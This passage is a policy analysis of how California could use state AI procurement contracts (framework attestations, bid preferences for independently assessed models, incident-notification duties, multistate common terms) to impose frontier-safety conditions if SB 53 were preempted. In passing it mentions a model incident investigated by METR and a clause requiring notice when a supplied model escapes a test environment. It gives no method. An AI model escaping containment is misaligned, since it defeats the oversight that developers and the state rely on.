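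California's general whistleblower law would remain in force, and it would probably protect an employee who exposed a false certification to the state. The FRONTIER Act might also leave SB 53's whistleblower section in place, because whistleblowing is not among the subjects its ban covers.

Losing a contract can cost a developer more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. California State University's contract with OpenAI is worth $13 million a year. But the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) puts the median at about $1 million in a set of more than 600 state AI contracts. Unlike a fine, ending a contract also deprives the state of the product. The state could instead set a fixed payment for each missed report, but courts generally enforce such payments only if they are a reasonable estimate of the harm.

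### Proposals so far

No known proposal from 2025 or 2026 would make state contracts depend on how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The closest is the Federation of American Scientists' plan for standard AI clauses, stricter review of riskier purchases and mandatory vendor fact sheets. The federation's analysis of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah found that 77% of provisions were boilerplate, 3% addressed cybersecurity and 2.4% addressed fairness and accountability. But the plan mainly addresses how agencies use AI on the public rather than frontier safety.

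Supporters of stricter frontier rules have mostly pursued statutes. California Governor Newsom's November recommendations would bind developers directly. In New York, a proposed second version of the RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing resources AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). AVERI urged Newsom to call a special session or use existing authorities to act on his recommendations, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), and those authorities include purchasing.

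The four designs below are therefore illustrations.

| Design | What it covers | Who checks | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation that the developer follows its published safety framework | Practices described in the framework | No one, unless the state hires an assessor | End of the contract, or fraud liability for a knowing falsehood |
| Bid preference for models assessed by a certified verification organization | The assessed model | The verification organization | Loss of the preference |
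| Duty to notify the state of serious incidents | The supplied model and the systems that store it | No one directly; the state relies on staff, journalists or victims to reveal hidden incidents | Withheld payment or end of the contract |
| Common terms adopted by several states | Whatever the shared clause covers, across more sales | A lead state or shared assessor | Each state enforces its own contract |

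### An attestation about the safety framework

Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53's approach as "trust but verify." An attestation would rely on trust alone unless the state paid for verification.

Without SB 53, a developer could also weaken its framework the day before signing and truthfully attest to following it. The state could close much of this loophole by naming a dated version of the framework in the contract, requiring notice of changes, and keeping the right to end the contract if the developer weakens its commitments.

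A reseller cannot know whether a developer follows its framework, and would probably sign only "to the best of its knowledge". The department should instead ask for a statement signed by the developer and attached to the reseller's bid. Most developers could easily provide one. If a developer refused, the state could only buy something else, and would not know whether the developer was breaking its framework or just avoiding legal risk.

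### A preference for independently assessed models

A bid preference, which gives an offer extra points or treats its price as lower when staff compare bids, could give developers a reason to use the verification organizations that SB 813 creates. The 2025 version of that bill offered a much bigger incentive, civil immunity for harms caused by certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). In the final text published by GovBuddy, an audit that follows the state's standards is only relevant evidence in a lawsuit. SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier, so it would probably survive preemption more easily than SB 53.

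A preference is worth more on a larger contract. If staff treated an assessed model's price as 5% lower, the preference would be worth about $650,000 a year on a contract like California State University's, but $50,000 in total on a $1 million contract.

Serious assessments can cost far more than $50,000. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 in computing credits to investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. OpenAI provided the credits free, and the investigation relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. SB 813 allows verifiers to charge market rates to the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It would be harder to judge whether a verifier that accepted donated credits was independent.

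A preference also works only when bids offer different models. Two resellers offering the same assessed model would get the same advantage, and a preference would have no effect on a purchase without competition, like California State University's. If every developer refused to be assessed, none would be at a disadvantage. California could make assessment mandatory instead, but then it might have no eligible product to buy.

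SB 813 requires GovOps to state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any model. A purchasing preference would not contradict that statement if departments treated an assessment as evidence about a product, as they do a security certificate.

### A duty to report incidents

A notification clause could require the same four items as SB 53's incident reports: the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. It could also define incidents more broadly than SB 53 does and require notice whenever the supplied model gets out of a test environment, even if no one is hurt.

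That clause would have covered the Hugging Face case only if one of the models involved was also in a product the state used. A clause covering all of a developer's models would cover more cases, but a court would be more likely to treat it as regulation.

Resellers would slow the reports down. If the developer, the publisher of the phone assistant, and the reseller each had 72 hours to notify the next party, a report could take nine days to reach the state. That is within SB 53's 15-day limit but well past its 24-hour deadline for incidents that threaten lives. A report might never reach the state if the publisher's contract didn't require the developer to report incidents.

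The state could ask the developer to report directly to Cal OES, which has more relevant expertise than a benefits department. But a contract notice might not get the public records exemption that SB 53 gives to statutory reports. Without another legal basis for confidentiality, developers would probably disclose as little as possible or refuse the reporting clause.

### Common terms across several states

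Several states could jointly adopt any of these three clauses. A developer would then have more revenue at stake but would need to prepare only one set of documents. California, New York and Illinois would be sensible states to start with. New York's frontier law already uses California's main definitions, so a developer would not have to work with a different set of terms for each state.

The Federation of American Scientists warns that cooperative purchasing can also lock many jurisdictions into the same terms. A bad definition of a safety incident would then affect 20 states at once, possibly for years. NASPO ValuePoint's current software contracts run until 2036, so states would need to put any new clause in their own addenda and leave room to revise it.

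A developer could try to break up the group by offering individual states a discount to buy on the developer's terms. States can already get large discounts through the federal schedule, which has no state safety clause. They could agree not to use it, but a governor facing budget cuts might break that promise. Resellers are another problem, because the developer may not have signed any of the group's contracts.

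### The case for using purchasing

Purchasing is sometimes faster than legislation, as Casey argued in her Bloomberg Government commentary. California published its GenAI purchasing guidelines just over six months after Newsom ordered them. But the standard contract terms took about 17 months, roughly as long as SB 813 took to get from its March 2025 version to Newsom's signature, and N-5-26 has produced no known certification in eight months. Purchasing would be faster than SB 53 only if officials had a clause ready before Congress acted.

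The second argument is that purchasing is harder to preempt. Ropes & Gray notes that N-5-26 appears designed to fit the exception for state procurement in the White House's March framework. Morgan Lewis is more cautious and says the new conditions could become "de facto regulatory obligations". It also sees a possible preemption challenge if California rejects a federal supply chain finding for a contract that uses federal money.

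The Governor of California made the state's defense harder by calling procurement, in the preamble to N-5-26, one of the most powerful tools governments have "to shape market behavior". If Congress overrode SB 53 and the state soon copied it into its contracts, a developer could quote that line against the state. A few clauses tied to particular products would be safer, though they would replace less of the law.

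Supporters also expect other customers to copy California. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a public affairs firm, called the order "a pretty powerful signal to the market" in Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026). Ropes & Gray compares the order to privacy law, where companies typically extend what they build for California to every other state. That comparison supports frontier laws better than purchasing rules, because California's privacy statutes apply to companies whether or not they sell to the government. Banks or hospitals could still adopt a purchasing clause if they found it useful in their own contracts, and publishing the wording would make that easier.

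### The case against

Several policy sources told Axios that N-5-26 may lack strong legal force, although they expected it to influence companies. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, argues by contrast that the order applies stringent standards without the evidence Newsom demanded when he vetoed SB 1047. The order has not imposed any standards so far, so the first criticism fits better. R Street's objection would become more serious if officials adopted a certification without first testing whether it predicts safer models.

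Small vendors would face the same kind of burden here that ProMarket describes in green purchasing. A publisher that spent $100,000 on compliance, for example, would use up a tenth of a $1 million contract. States could avoid most of the problem by using SB 53's thresholds, so that only large frontier developers had to prepare safety documents. Publishers and resellers would just pass those documents on.

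Fifty sets of terms would also split the market, as Casey warned. Morgan Lewis expects different federal and state certifications to create conflicting obligations for some companies, but notes that contractors have faced such conflicts before. Since early 2025, for example, the federal government has prohibited certain diversity practices that some states still require in their contracts. Even with that experience, companies have to pay for the extra legal work. Common terms would reduce the differences among states, but not between the states and the federal government.

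The Trump administration has complained that state rules may make developers alter truthful outputs. The same complaint could be made about N-5-26's proposed certification on harmful bias, although the administration's own "unbiased AI" terms are open to it too. A clause on incident reports or the security of model weights avoids most of this problem because it doesn't dictate a model's outputs. A clause on misuse may not avoid it, since a safeguard against biological weapons works partly by making a model refuse to answer.

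The most serious objection is that a developer can decline the sale. Casey wrote that AI vendors cannot afford to walk away from California. But in the same commentary she described Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, which risked far more money than any known state contract is worth. A supporter could reply that a public refusal would embarrass a developer, especially if its rivals had accepted the state's terms, and that few companies would give up even a small contract to avoid sending documents they already have.

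That reply works for conditions that are easy to meet, but it also means that the developers most likely to accept are those that would disclose the information anyway. A developer with something to hide could give up its sales to the state and keep its private customers in California, whereas under SB 53 it would still have to disclose.
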